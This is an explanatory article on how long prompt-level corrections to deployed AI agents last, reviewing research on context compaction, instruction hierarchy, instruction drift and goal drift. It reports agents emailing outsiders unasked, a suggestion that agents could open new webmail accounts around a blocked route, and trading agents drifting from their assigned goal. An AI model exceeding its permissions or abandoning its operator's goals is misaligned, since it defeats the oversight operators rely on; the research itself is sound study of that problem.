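# How long prompt-level fixes to deployed AI agents last

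## What a prompt-level patch is and what it must survive

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a command line, and so acts over many steps with little human input. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it. When an agent misbehaves, its operator can seldom change the model, because another company usually trained it and retraining is slow even for that company. But the operator can change the text the agent reads. A prompt-level patch, or patch for short, is a correction made this way. It can be a new line in the agent's standing instructions, a message to the agent while it works, or a note in a file it consults.

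A patch takes a minute to write and may work immediately. Whether it still works a hundred steps later depends on what the surrounding software does to the text and how much the text influences the model relative to everything else in the context.

### How an agent runs

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. The model takes in text, produces more text, and keeps nothing from the exchange. An agent appears to remember its last action only because other software, called the harness, includes a record of that action in the next call. The harness also assembles the rest of the text, runs the tools and manages the history. Anthropic describes its coding agent, Claude Code, as the harness and its model, Claude, as the model inside it.

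Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of a user asking an agent to fix the failing tests in one file. In the first call, the model requests the test command, and the harness runs it and returns three failures. In the second, the model requests the contents of two files. In the third, it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which pass. In the fourth, it writes a closing sentence and requests no tool, which ends the loop. Each call includes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before the conversation), the tool definitions, and the whole history so far, including tool outputs. Larger jobs chain dozens of tool calls.

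All of this has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at one time. Many recent Claude models Anthropic lists accept a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but long jobs can still fill a window. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single run of some agent benchmarks produces several hundred thousand tokens on average, more than many models can hold. Near the limit, most harnesses use compaction, in which the model summarises the work so far, the history is discarded and the model continues from the summary. ChatGPT instead cuts long conversations, favouring the newest and most relevant parts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, warns that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. A context reset is any event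 that removes history in this way, including the start of a new session.

A prompt-level patch has to be in the context window at every call where it matters, and the model has to act on it each time.

### Three places for the same rule

Suppose a company runs an agent that arranges meetings and circulates reports among its staff. The agent has begun emailing suppliers and journalists without being asked, and the operator wants it to stop. The patch reads, "Do not email anyone outside the company." The operator can put that sentence in the system prompt, in a message in the conversation, or in a file that the harness loads. Harnesses differ, but Anthropic documents Claude Code in enough detail to show what happens to the sentence during events that could stop it from working. The last row covers subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a job, each with its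 own context window.

| Event | Rule in the system prompt | Rule in a message | Rule in the main project file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next model call | Present | Present, as part of the history | Present |
| Compaction | Unchanged | Present only if the summary restates it | Harness loads it again from disk |
| New session | Present if the operator launches with the same prompt | Gone | Harness loads it at the start |
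| Subagent | Absent unless its own prompt contains the rule | Absent unless the main agent passes it on | Usually loaded |

Compaction does not affect the system prompt, which is never part of the message history, but configuration mistakes can remove a patch placed there. Claude Code takes additions to the system prompt as a launch option, so a script that omits the option starts the agent without the patch. A colleague who redeploys the agent from last month's template also removes the patch without noticing. If a harness reads the system prompt only at launch, the operator has to restart a running agent before a new patch takes effect.

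A message takes effect sooner. If the operator types a correction while tools are running, the model receives it after those calls finish and before its next step, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. A call that is already sending an email will still send it unless the operator presses the key that cancels the call. The message then becomes part of the conversation history, which the harness resubmits with every model call. But compaction replaces that history with a summary, and in the runs that Salle and colleagues examined, the first summary omitted about one in three of the task's rules. Rewinding the conversation to a point before the correction also removes it, while resuming a saved session restores it.

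The third place is a file. Claude Code loads a project file named CLAUDE.md at the start of each session and reads it from disk again after compaction, which makes it a good place for a lasting rule. An edit made between those two moments may not reach an agent that is already working. Anthropic explains that a project file in a subfolder loads only when the agent accesses another file there, and that after a compaction it stays out of the context until that happens again. An email rule in the folder of letter templates would therefore be missing whenever the agent wrote a letter without opening a template. If such a file exceeds a size limit (40,000 characters for a 200,000-token window), the model receives only the beginning, with a note to read the rest. A project may also keep its rules in AGENTS.md, a file that several makers' agents share. By default, if a developer adds a private CLAUDE.local.md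 to that project, Claude Code stops reading AGENTS.md, including any patch in it, in that developer's sessions.

An operator can also tell the agent to remember the rule. Claude Code then saves a note in its automatic memory, a folder of notes that the model writes for itself. Only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the folder's index load at the start of a session, and the detailed notes load only when the model opens them. As the index nears its limit, the harness prompts the model to merge or drop stale entries, so whether the patch survives depends partly on the agent's own judgement of what is stale.

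### Which instruction wins

Presence in the window does not settle what the model does, because other text in the window may ask for the opposite. A user may tell the agent to send a quotation to a client. Developers therefore train models to rank instructions by their source. Wallace and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024 under the name of instruction hierarchy, and Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give it a compact definition. Order the sources from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, tool. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set that the i-th source's instructions allow. Then, going down the list,

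Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some response lies in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

A lower-priority source can narrow the agent's choice of responses, but it cannot allow one that a higher-priority source has ruled out. If the email rule is in the system prompt, a user's request to send the weekly report to the sales team is compatible with it, so both instructions apply. A request to email the quotation to the client conflicts with the rule, so the rule overrides it.

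OpenAI reserves its "system" level for itself, so a business that builds on its models writes "developer" messages, which rank one level lower but still above the user's. Within a rank, OpenAI lets a later message supersede an earlier one that it contradicts. A patch sent as a user message therefore overrides last week's request to contact journalists, but next week's request to write to a client overrides the patch. Tool output has no authority of its own, so an operator who emails the rule to the agent's inbox has only supplied information. Project files fall in between. OpenAI expects a coding model to treat the user as having implicitly lent authority to an AGENTS file, while Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md in the conversation after the system prompt, not as part of it.

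Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets a looser ranking. It gives most trust to Anthropic, then to operators, then to users, but adds that "this is not a strict hierarchy". If unverified text in the user's turn is presented as the operator's, Claude should be wary of giving it more than a user's authority, but it can be less wary when the text calls for more caution. This helps the email rule, which a model would accept even from a user. The model would be more resistant to a later message lifting the ban.

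Developers aim for these rankings, but training achieves them imperfectly. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, on conflicts between instructions of different rank. Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, but the score on one test of conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%. Many of these tests involve deliberate attempts to break the rule, so the remaining failures don't show how often an ordinary working agent would break it. The improvement does show that following the ranking is a learned tendency, which more training can strengthen. Prompting alone seems to help little. *IHEval*, a 2025 benchmark reviewed in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), found that performance dropped sharply when instructions conflicted and that stating the hierarchy in the prompt brought little benefit.

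### Three ways to fail

Retention is whether the patch is still in the agent's context at a given moment, while compliance is whether the agent acts as the patch requires.

A patch can fail because it is no longer in the context. The agent then acts as it would have without the rule, and to the recipient of the email this looks exactly like disobedience. Only a record of what the harness sent to the model shows whether the rule was there. In Claude Code, a command lists the instruction files that loaded.

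A patch can also be present and have no effect. Anthropic tells its customers that Claude treats project files as "context, not enforced configuration", and that strict compliance is not guaranteed, especially where instructions are vague or conflict. Files of more than about 200 lines may reduce adherence further. For an action that must never happen, the company recommends a hook, which is code that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before a tool call. The hook can reject the call whatever the model has decided. A hook that refuses outside addresses is not a prompt-level patch, because it changes what the agent can do, not what it reads. It also works only on the routes it covers. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, discusses AI Village, a project whose agents had sent unsolicited emails and whose staff responded by changing the prompt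 and messaging the agents. Willison at first thought it better to disable the agents' email accounts, then realised that agents with free use of a computer could open a webmail account elsewhere, where the written rule would still apply.

The remaining failure is harder to see because the agent obeys in the case that prompted the patch but not in similar ones. An operator who checks the patch by repeating the original situation will find that it works. Suppose the operator wrote the email rule after the agent messaged a journalist. The agent stops writing to journalists, but then sends a supplier a calendar invitation, shares a document with an outside address, or decides that a contractor counts as part of the company. Some of these arguably do not break the rule's wording, but the operator wanted none of them. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should respect the implied intent of an instruction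 as well as its letter, but OpenAI concedes in the same document that its production models do not yet fully match the spec. The usual advice on writing instructions may make the problem worse. Anthropic recommends rules concrete enough to verify, such as naming the test command to run before each commit instead of just asking for changes to be tested. Concrete wording probably improves compliance in the case it names but leaves similar cases uncovered.

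### Putting the failures together

A simple formula shows how retention and compliance combine. It is this reference's own aid and does not come from any of the studies:

violation rate = r(1 − c) + (1 − r)f

The violation rate is the share of occasions on which the agent breaks the rule, out of all those on which it could. It depends on retention r, the share of those occasions on which the rule is in the context; compliance c, the share of occasions with the rule present on which the agent obeys it; and f, the violation rate without the rule. With r = 0.6, c = 0.95 and f = 0.5, the violation rate is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.23. The agent obeys the rule 95% of the time when the rule is in the context, but still breaks it on nearly a quarter of all occasions, mostly because the rule is missing from the context. Perfect compliance would reduce the rate only to 0.20, whereas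 perfect retention would reduce it to 0.05.

Even a violation rate of 0.05 per occasion adds up over many occasions. If the occasions were independent, an agent with 20 chances to email an outsider would do so at least once with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real occasions are not independent, because a rule that has dropped out of a summary tends to stay out, so violations will cluster late in a session.

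The three quantities can also vary. Compliance may fall as the session grows, or when the task rewards the forbidden act. The no-rule rate f varies enormously from task to task. Where it is close to zero, a patch will look durable even if it vanished long ago, so a study needs a comparison run without the rule. The value of c depends on what the experimenter counts. The agent in the example would have a high c if the tests covered only emails to journalists, and a lower one if they also covered calendar invitations and shared documents.

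### Rules that arrive late

The largest gap in the evidence is that most studies give the agent its rule at the start, whereas a patch adds a rule after the agent has already behaved in ways the rule is meant to change. In Salle and colleagues' experiments, for example, the rules are in the first user message, and no run adds one midway.

The difference could make a patch more or less durable. When the operator adds the email rule, the history already contains the agent's own messages to suppliers, perhaps with replies awaiting an answer, and the model's input includes that record at every call along with the prohibition. A later summary might keep "follow up with the supplier" as an unfinished task and drop the sentence that forbids it. But a fresh correction sits near the end of the context, takes precedence over earlier messages at its own level, and refers to a concrete mistake still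 in view. It may also be more likely to survive the first compaction, because Claude Code's compaction is meant to keep the most recent exchanges intact, and less likely to survive the second, when it is old. An experiment that sets its rule at the start doesn't measure these effects, so its figures for r and c are only approximate for a patch and could be too high or too low.

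## Experiments on long sessions in which the rule stays in context

When a rule never leaves the context, retention is complete and the violation rate is 1 − c. The remaining question is whether compliance falls as the session grows. Researchers call this instruction drift, in which the model follows an instruction less often than it did at the start even though the instruction is still in its input. By the hundredth call, an email rule in the system prompt may share the context window with tens of thousands of words of calendar entries, replies and tool output.

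### Does length alone weaken a rule?

Much later work builds on an experiment by Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), reported in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of one chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each under its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." Then they went back to each round, replaced the incoming message with a test question and scored the new answer with a short program, such as one that estimated the probability that the answer was in French. Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B followed its system prompt less and less, and GPT-3.5 also drifted. Llama 2 also began to follow the other chatbot's instruction, which it had never received and could only pick up from the replies.

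The cause they proposed lies in attention, the operation by which a model draws on earlier text. For each new token, the model scores every earlier token for relevance and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. If the rule has score s and the other tokens have scores s₁, s₂ and so on, then

weight of the rule = exp(s) / [exp(s) + exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …].

According to the attention-dilution account, each new token adds a positive term to the softmax denominator, so the rule's weight shrinks even though its text is intact. Li and colleagues measured the attention weight on the system prompt in a smaller Llama 2 model and found that it fell in steps. It stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped when the other speaker's text arrived. Dilution alone would produce a smooth decline regardless of who was speaking. They offered the link between falling attention and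 drift as a hypothesis, and their models are now more than three years old.

In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) tested the cause more directly. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same text, and measured how far apart the model's internal states stayed. The gap shrank roughly as t^−α, where t is the number of tokens since the prompt and α was about 0.55 to 0.7 in most layers of the trained models. With α = 0.6, making the text ten times as long shrinks the gap to about a quarter of its size. Xiang then raised the prompt's attention scores by an amount that grows with length and cancels the dilution. In a model of 160 million parameters, this lowered α in the last layer from 0.65 to 0.25, while the same boost to an equally long stretch of ordinary text lowered α only to 0.53. Dilution therefore seems to be the reason a prompt's influence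 weakens in these networks.

With a milder boost, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model told to answer only in French kept to French throughout in 94% of long outputs, up from 31% without the boost. The 1.5-billion-parameter version already did so in 84% without any boost. A constant boost worked as well as one that grew with length, which suggests that the instruction just needed more weight. The models Xiang tested are tiny by current standards, and the paper does not establish whether the same rates hold in larger ones.

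*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested separately how the length and the content of surrounding text affect a model's ability to retrieve a statement. Each test hid one statement, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", in up to 32,000 tokens of other text and then asked for the code. When the other text was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered correctly at least 96% of the time at every length. When the other text was statements about codes, accuracy on long inputs fell to between 11% and 21%. Most of the drop came from statements that gave the river itself a different code.

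The attention formula accounts for this, because the scores enter as exponents. One rival with the same score as the rule halves the rule's weight. If ordinary tokens score 10 points lower, the same drop takes exp(10), or about 22,000, of them. Liu also found that in the same Qwen model, performance barely suffered until the weight on the right statement fell to about 0.35, and then it worsened steeply. A rule could therefore lose a good deal of weight with no visible effect, which would reconcile Xiang's steady fading with Liu's flat accuracy.

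Liu tested whether models of at most 3 billion parameters could recall facts, such as a code, which is different from obeying a rule. Added length also sometimes hurt performance. Blank padding of about 4,000 tokens cut a small model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 59% to 36%.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a test in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Every model had some runs in which it got stuck in loops and rarely recovered, but these failures had no clear relation to how full the context window was. The content of a session seems to matter more than its length. For the meeting agent, a thousand calendar entries may do little harm, but a single message from a supplier asking for a reply by email conflicts directly with the rule.

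### Where drift settles

If a rule lost influence at every turn, the agent should move further and further from it. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift instead settles at a finite level. They give the tested model and a reference model the same conversation and compare the probabilities that the two assign to each possible next token y. With q for the tested model and p for the reference, the divergence at turn t is

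Dₜ = Σ qₜ(y) log[qₜ(y) / pₜ(y)],

known as the KL divergence. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. The reference is GPT-4.1, which also receives the user's original goal, so Dₜ measures distance from what GPT-4.1 would do with that goal and is not a count of broken rules. The divergence then changes from turn to turn according to

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ.

Here g is the systematic movement at the current level of divergence, η is random variation and δ is the effect of a correction, such as a reminder. If g is positive when divergence is low and negative when it is high, divergence moves towards a level in between. Dongre and colleagues estimate that level by fitting a straight line to the change at each turn:

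Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ + noise.

The expected change in divergence is zero at D* = −a/b. Each turn multiplies the distance from D* by 1 + b, so divergence approaches D* only if b is between −2 and 0.

For Llama 3.1 8B without reminders, the fitted values are a = 29.202 and b = −1.432, which puts D* at about 20.4. If a conversation starts at a divergence of 10, the expected change is 29.2 − 14.3 = 14.9, so the next value is 24.9. That overshoots D*, so the next change is negative (29.2 − 35.6 = −6.4) and gives 18.5. The following values are 21.2 and 20.0, as divergence closes in on 20.4.

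Dongre and colleagues ran two tests. In one, models rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed constraints (exactly three bullet points, a formal tone, 100 to 200 words) while the user pressed for a chattier style. Reminders of the constraints came at turns 3 and 6. In the other, models played customers with a set goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, in simulated conversations with a shop or an airline. Reminders came at turns 4 and 7. Divergence did not grow steadily in either test. In the customer test, reminders cut average divergence by 6% to 12%, and a judge model's rating of the replies rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. In the rewriting test, reminders lowered the estimated D* from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 1.8 to 0.6 for GPT-4.1, but D* rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 3.1 70B.

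So drift did not keep growing over eight to ten turns. The evidence that something corrects the drift is weaker. If each turn's divergence varied randomly around a fixed average, independent of the turn before, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and the same fit would give a slope b of about −1. Without reminders, the slopes for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B are close to that, at −0.96 and −1.05.

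The fit for Llama 3.1 8B with reminders has a different problem, which is that its equation never settles at the reported D* of 17.6. The slope is −2.444, so each turn multiplies the distance from D* by −1.444. From a start of 10, the equation gives 28.5, then 1.8, then 40.3. The slope may be this extreme because an eight-turn conversation gives only seven changes to fit.

Even if compliance really does plateau, it could do so at an unacceptable level, such as one where the agent still emails suppliers every day. Apart from GPT-4.1, the tested models were open models from 2024.

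### How much periodic reminders help

Li and colleagues had already found that repeating the system prompt before the user's messages reduced drift in Llama 2, especially in later rounds, but used context space and somewhat reduced general accuracy. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested reminders over 28 turns on much stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models played a student with ADHD telling a friend about school. After every four turns, four judge models rated the student's symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so the symptoms had nearly vanished by the end, even though the system prompt still described them.

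The researchers compared three kinds of text: a two-sentence reminder to stick to the persona, a full restatement of the persona, and an instruction that a separate monitoring model wrote after comparing the student's recent and initial behaviour. The ranges in the table cover both reminders given on a fixed schedule and those triggered by a drop in the score.

| Text added during the conversation | Reduction in the rate of decline | Median change in score |
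|---|---|---|
| None | – | −21.0 |
| Two-sentence reminder | 22–27% | −15.5 to −15.2 |
| Full persona restated | 35–38% | −13.2 to −12.9 |
| Instruction targeted at recent behaviour | 87% | −6.9 |

Nothing stopped the decline completely. Sending a reminder after a measured drop worked no better than sending it on a schedule, perhaps because the reminder came only after the drop had happened.

The effect of each reminder was also brief. In this experiment, a reminder stayed in the context for only one reply. On the fixed schedule, the score barely moved over the four turns after a reminder (−0.55 points for the short version, +0.82 for the full one) and fell by about five points over four turns without one. The five-point drop somewhat overstates the relapse because it includes the decline before the first reminder. Using five reminders instead of three improved the result only slightly.

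The 87% may overstate the benefit an operator would see, because the monitoring model saw ratings on the same scale that the researchers used to judge success and could aim its instructions at that measure. It is still plausible that specific corrections work better. "You have just shared a document with a supplier, and the email rule covers that too" gives an agent more information than "Remember your rules," but someone, or some program, has to notice the document before writing such a message. An experiment on agents suggests that it also matters whether the model has to keep expressing something, as with a persona, or refrain from something, as with a ban.

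### Prohibitions and required actions

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 models from eight providers in 4,416 trials of the simulated job of finding out why a web application had failed. At turn 2 the agent read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three required every reply to open with "STATUS:", include the incident number and end with an audit tag. The other five prohibited bullet points, headers, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". The user then kept asking the agent to continue, and at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25 asked for a detailed summary of the incident. A program checked that summary against all eight rules.

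The agent read the rules in a file it opened during the session, so they resemble a patch in a project file more than a rule in the system prompt. But the agent read them before doing most of the work, and the operator had not yet seen it break them.

The headline result covers only one model, Mistral Large 3, and one rule, a ban on bullet points. The model obeyed the ban in 73% of summaries at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but included the incident number every time. Gamage recorded results for each rule for four models. The table gives percentage compliance at turns 5 and 25 in the runs without extra material.

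| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 120B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include incident number | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 37 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 57 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| End with audit tag | 100 → 100 | 47 → 33 | 43 → 87 | 100 → 100 |
| No bullet points | 73 → 20 | 60 → 10 | 77 → 63 | 100 → 100 |
| No code blocks | 100 → 53 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
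| No headers | 100 → 87 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| No first person | 100 → 97 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 100 |
| No "however" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 100 |

Most prohibitions held up well. At turn 25, Qwen 3.5 still followed four of the five at least 93% of the time, but it included the audit tag, a required action, only a third of the time. The prohibitions that decayed steeply were those on bullet points and, in Mistral, code blocks, which models tend to produce when asked for a detailed technical summary. The narrower claim that a rule against a strong habit weakens, at least in some models, fits the data better than the paper's title. Gemma hardly broke a rule at any point in the session. GPT-4o mini broke at least one in every trial from turn 5 onwards, so no decay could be seen. Many of the 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, date from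 2024.

Gamage attributes the decay to attention dilution. In some trials the harness also loaded 20 definitions of cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in total, which raised the failure rate in most models. Two models were also tested with neutral definitions of at least the same length. These reproduced 38% of the increase in failures in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B. As in Liu's experiment, the content of the extra text did more harm than its length.

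Another explanation is that required actions are visible in the history. Each reply that contains the incident number is an example the agent can copy in its next reply. A reply without bullet points doesn't show that the agent was following a rule, but a single violation adds bullet points to the history, which the agent can also copy.

Other work supports the idea that models copy themselves. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) links agents' repetition to how they attend to matching parts of their own earlier turns. Training that suppressed this attention pattern was associated with better performance, though the paper does not claim to prove causation. In *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026), hiding the commitments in Qwen3-8B's earlier replies helped mainly when the model had anchored on an earlier wrong answer. Xiang found something similar when models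 wrote freely from a prompt. After 512 tokens, a simple classifier could no longer recover the prompt's details from the text, but it could usually still tell which language the prompt had used. A model continues in French because the text so far is in French, but the text does not reinforce a rule against emailing outsiders in the same way.

Nemotron's compliance with required actions rose from between 37% and 57% at turn 5 to between 87% and 100% at turn 25, which is what accumulating examples would produce. Gamage instead takes the low start as evidence that traces don't explain everything, because if they did, every model would comply from the start. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, as Gamage acknowledges. A better test would replace the agent's earlier replies with perfectly compliant ones and see whether the decay disappears.

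The answer matters for patches because many are prohibitions that operators add when the history already contains violations. If traces drive behaviour, it may help to turn the ban into a visible action, such as "Before each email, write the recipient's domain and whether it is internal." Starting a new session with a clean history may also help. The study tested neither remedy. Visible actions can also mislead whoever monitors the agent. At turn 13, all of Mistral's replies included the incident number, but 63% broke the bullet-point rule.

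Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions at least every 10 turns for Mistral and every 7 for Qwen, just before compliance would fall below half. Gamage says this restores compliance, but none of the paper's three experimental conditions includes a repetition. The estimate for Mistral is also rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 17 turns. With the extra tool definitions loaded, Qwen obeyed the bullet-point rule only 10% of the time at turn 5, so a reminder at turn 7 would come too late.

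### Corrections that arrive midway

Experiments with coding agents resemble patching more closely, because users correct the agents as they work. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built 61 programming tasks in which requirements arrive in stages. In a drawing program, for example, the user first asks for connected shapes and later wants the connectors to reroute when someone drags a shape. If a connector stays in its old position, the user reports the fault. The agent keeps the same files and conversation throughout, and each stage counts as correct only if every requirement so far works. The 12 models ran in Claude Code and included GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, so the systems tested were much stronger than those in most of the drift experiments.

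When a stage failed its checks, the agent received a report of the failure and could revise its work up to twice. Only 15.4% of failed stages became fully correct. Of the individual repairs that succeeded, 20.9% left another stated requirement unmet. Some fixes and features also stopped working later. Of the requirements that had worked at one stage and were checked again, 11.4% failed a later check.

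The 15.4% figure covers only stages that the agent had already failed, which are the hard ones, so it does not estimate how often agents obey corrections. An agent can fully accept a bug report and still lack the skill to fix the bug, whereas not sending an email takes no skill. In three-quarters of the runs that ended in failure, the agent either skipped a relevant check of what the user would actually do or tested a stand-in for it. When a new request supplied information that the agent could not have had before, agents implemented it at the first attempt 77.3% of the time, so text that arrives midway does change what they do. Allowing corrections also raised the share of tasks completed from 51.6% to 64.1%.

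The pattern of partial repair probably carries over to patches. An agent that fixes the reported symptom but leaves a related fault in place is like one that stops writing to journalists but sends a supplier a calendar invitation. Models that responded quickly to a correction also weren't always good at preserving its effect. Grok 4.6 repaired the largest share of failed stages but was the worst at keeping working features intact. DeepSeek V4 Flash repaired about twice the share that V4.1 Flash did, but V4.1 broke less of what already worked. An operator who checks a patch only on the agent's next step learns whether the agent responded to it, but not whether the effect lasts.

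### When patches pile up

Operators tend to add a line to the system prompt or project file after each incident, and few delete old ones. Even if each rule works well alone, small failure rates add up over many rules, as they do over many occasions.

Compliance with each rule may also fall as the number of rules grows. *@skills* (2026), which reviews earlier work on instructions for agents, reports that the best of the leading models in one benchmark followed 68% of instructions when given 500 at once. The figure predates the strongest current models, and few operators have 500 rules, so it mainly shows that a limit exists.

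*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that an instruction to use a particular reasoning framework worked in a 10-line prompt but was less effective in a 60-line one. The paper suggests that blunter instructions nearby, such as a 30-word limit, drew the model's attention away from it. It does not demonstrate this, and the longer prompt may simply have contained instructions that conflicted with the framework.

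The evidence for long AGENTS.md files is even more indirect. Anthropic advises keeping project files under about 200 lines, but Liu's results suggest that the kind of line matters more than the number. Two rules on the same subject may do much more harm than a page of neutral background. For example, an operator might ban outside email in March, then add a line in May that lets suppliers receive calendar invitations. Both lines affect what the agent may send to a supplier, but the file doesn't specify how they fit together.

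Liu measured how such rival statements affect the recall of a fact. With 2,048 tokens of context, one rival statement cut the typical probability of the correct code to about a quarter of its value in a short context, and six or more cut it to about 3%. A large model following rules will not degrade at the same rate as a small one looking up codes, but the experiment is still a reason to rewrite the March rule to include the exception rather than append a second rule below it.

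## Experiments in which the rule competes with another goal

Many patches forbid something useful, which gives the agent a reason to break them. For example, an agent that obeys a ban on outside email may fail to arrange a meeting with a supplier, even though that is its job. A rule against bullet points creates no such conflict. Researchers study goal drift, a shift in an agent's behaviour away from its assigned goal towards another one, by giving an agent a rule or goal and then a reason to depart from it, such as a rival objective or a record of contrary behaviour. The instruction stays in the context in nearly all of these experiments, so they measure compliance.

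### A trading agent with two goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put a language model in charge of a fictional hedge fund's portfolio. The system prompt set one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. At each step, representing three months, the agent received a budget, prices, news and email, and bought or sold stocks. Each stock suited only one of the two goals. Stakeholders' emails and news stories contained arguments for the other goal, and once the agent began to pursue that goal, it received approving coverage. No message included a direct instruction to change goals.

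The drift score compares each run with a baseline run that had no such pressure:

drift through action = φ_b − φ_e

φ is the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks suited to its assigned goal, in the baseline run (φ_b) and under pressure (φ_e). The score is φ_b − φ_e, or zero if that is negative. If the agent put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. Comparing against the baseline separates the effect of the pressure from ordinary bad trading.

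With a system prompt that only stated the goal, all four models drifted over 30 steps. When the goal was profit, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini ended with scores between 0.5 and 0.6, while the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o ended above 0.9. When the goal was low emissions, the scores were between 0.25 and 0.37. A stronger prompt, which added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other measure completely, nearly eliminated the drift.

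A few extra sentences could therefore determine whether the same model, under the same pressure, kept to its goal or abandoned it. Those sentences named the competing consideration and ruled it out. An operator who expects suppliers to ask for replies could try the same with the email rule: "Do not email anyone outside the company, even when an outsider asks for a reply."

### Returning to a goal after pursuing another

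The strong prompt was less effective when the agent had to switch goals. In this version of the task, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached a set size, and then to pursue low emissions. The agent had to check the fund's size itself to know when to switch. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 steps, or about 91,000 tokens at the longest, and the low-emissions phase, which was the one scored, lasted ten steps.

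After the switch, the agent had to act against almost everything in its history, as a patched agent does. Unlike a patched agent, it had been told about the change from the beginning, and its earlier behaviour had been correct.

The agent also entered the second phase holding the wrong stocks, so Arike and colleagues added a score for drift through inaction: the share of the final portfolio still in the wrong stocks, minus the same share in the baseline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for drift through action in all 240 runs, but its inaction score was 0.72 after a 64-step profit phase with stakeholders arguing for profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps, even without pressure. Across models, drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through action, although the system prompt explicitly told the agents to sell high-emission stocks in the second phase.

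A patched agent could fail in the same way by stopping new violations but leaving old ones in place. The meeting agent might send no more emails to suppliers but leave three scheduled messages in its outbox and a journalist on a recurring invitation. An operator who watches only for new emails would miss both. It would be safer for the patch to list what the agent must undo and for the operator to check the outbox.

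The researchers also tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with one token repeated to the same length, drift was much lower for almost every model, which fits the earlier finding that length alone has little effect. When they instead replaced the agent's own replies with meaningless strings, drift rose with the number of such replies, which is consistent with models copying the pattern of their earlier turns. Most of the correlations behind this result were not statistically significant, so the researchers treat it as suggestive.

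In another test, they cleared the agent's context at the end of the profit phase but kept the system prompt and the portfolio. A longer profit phase then did not lead to more drift. Restarting an agent after patching its system prompt may therefore work better than repeating the patch in a long conversation, provided the agent does not need the history for its work.

### Taking over a drifting history

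The four models in that experiment date from 2024. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the trading task on newer ones, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their score describes the portfolio at a given step t:

drift at t = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / T

The score is 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M)/T, where S is the money in stocks suited to the assigned goal, M is the money in other stocks and T is the total budget. If the agent has invested everything, the score equals the share of the budget in the wrong stocks. With 70 units in the right stocks and 30 in the wrong ones, it is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. An agent that sells the wrong stocks can return to a score of zero.

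Under pressure alone, all the newer models showed zero or near-zero drift over 30 steps. The researchers then gave each newer model a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, presented as the conversation so far, and let the model continue for ten more steps. The system prompt still set the original goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted on their own, continued GPT-4o mini's drift and generally drifted further. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

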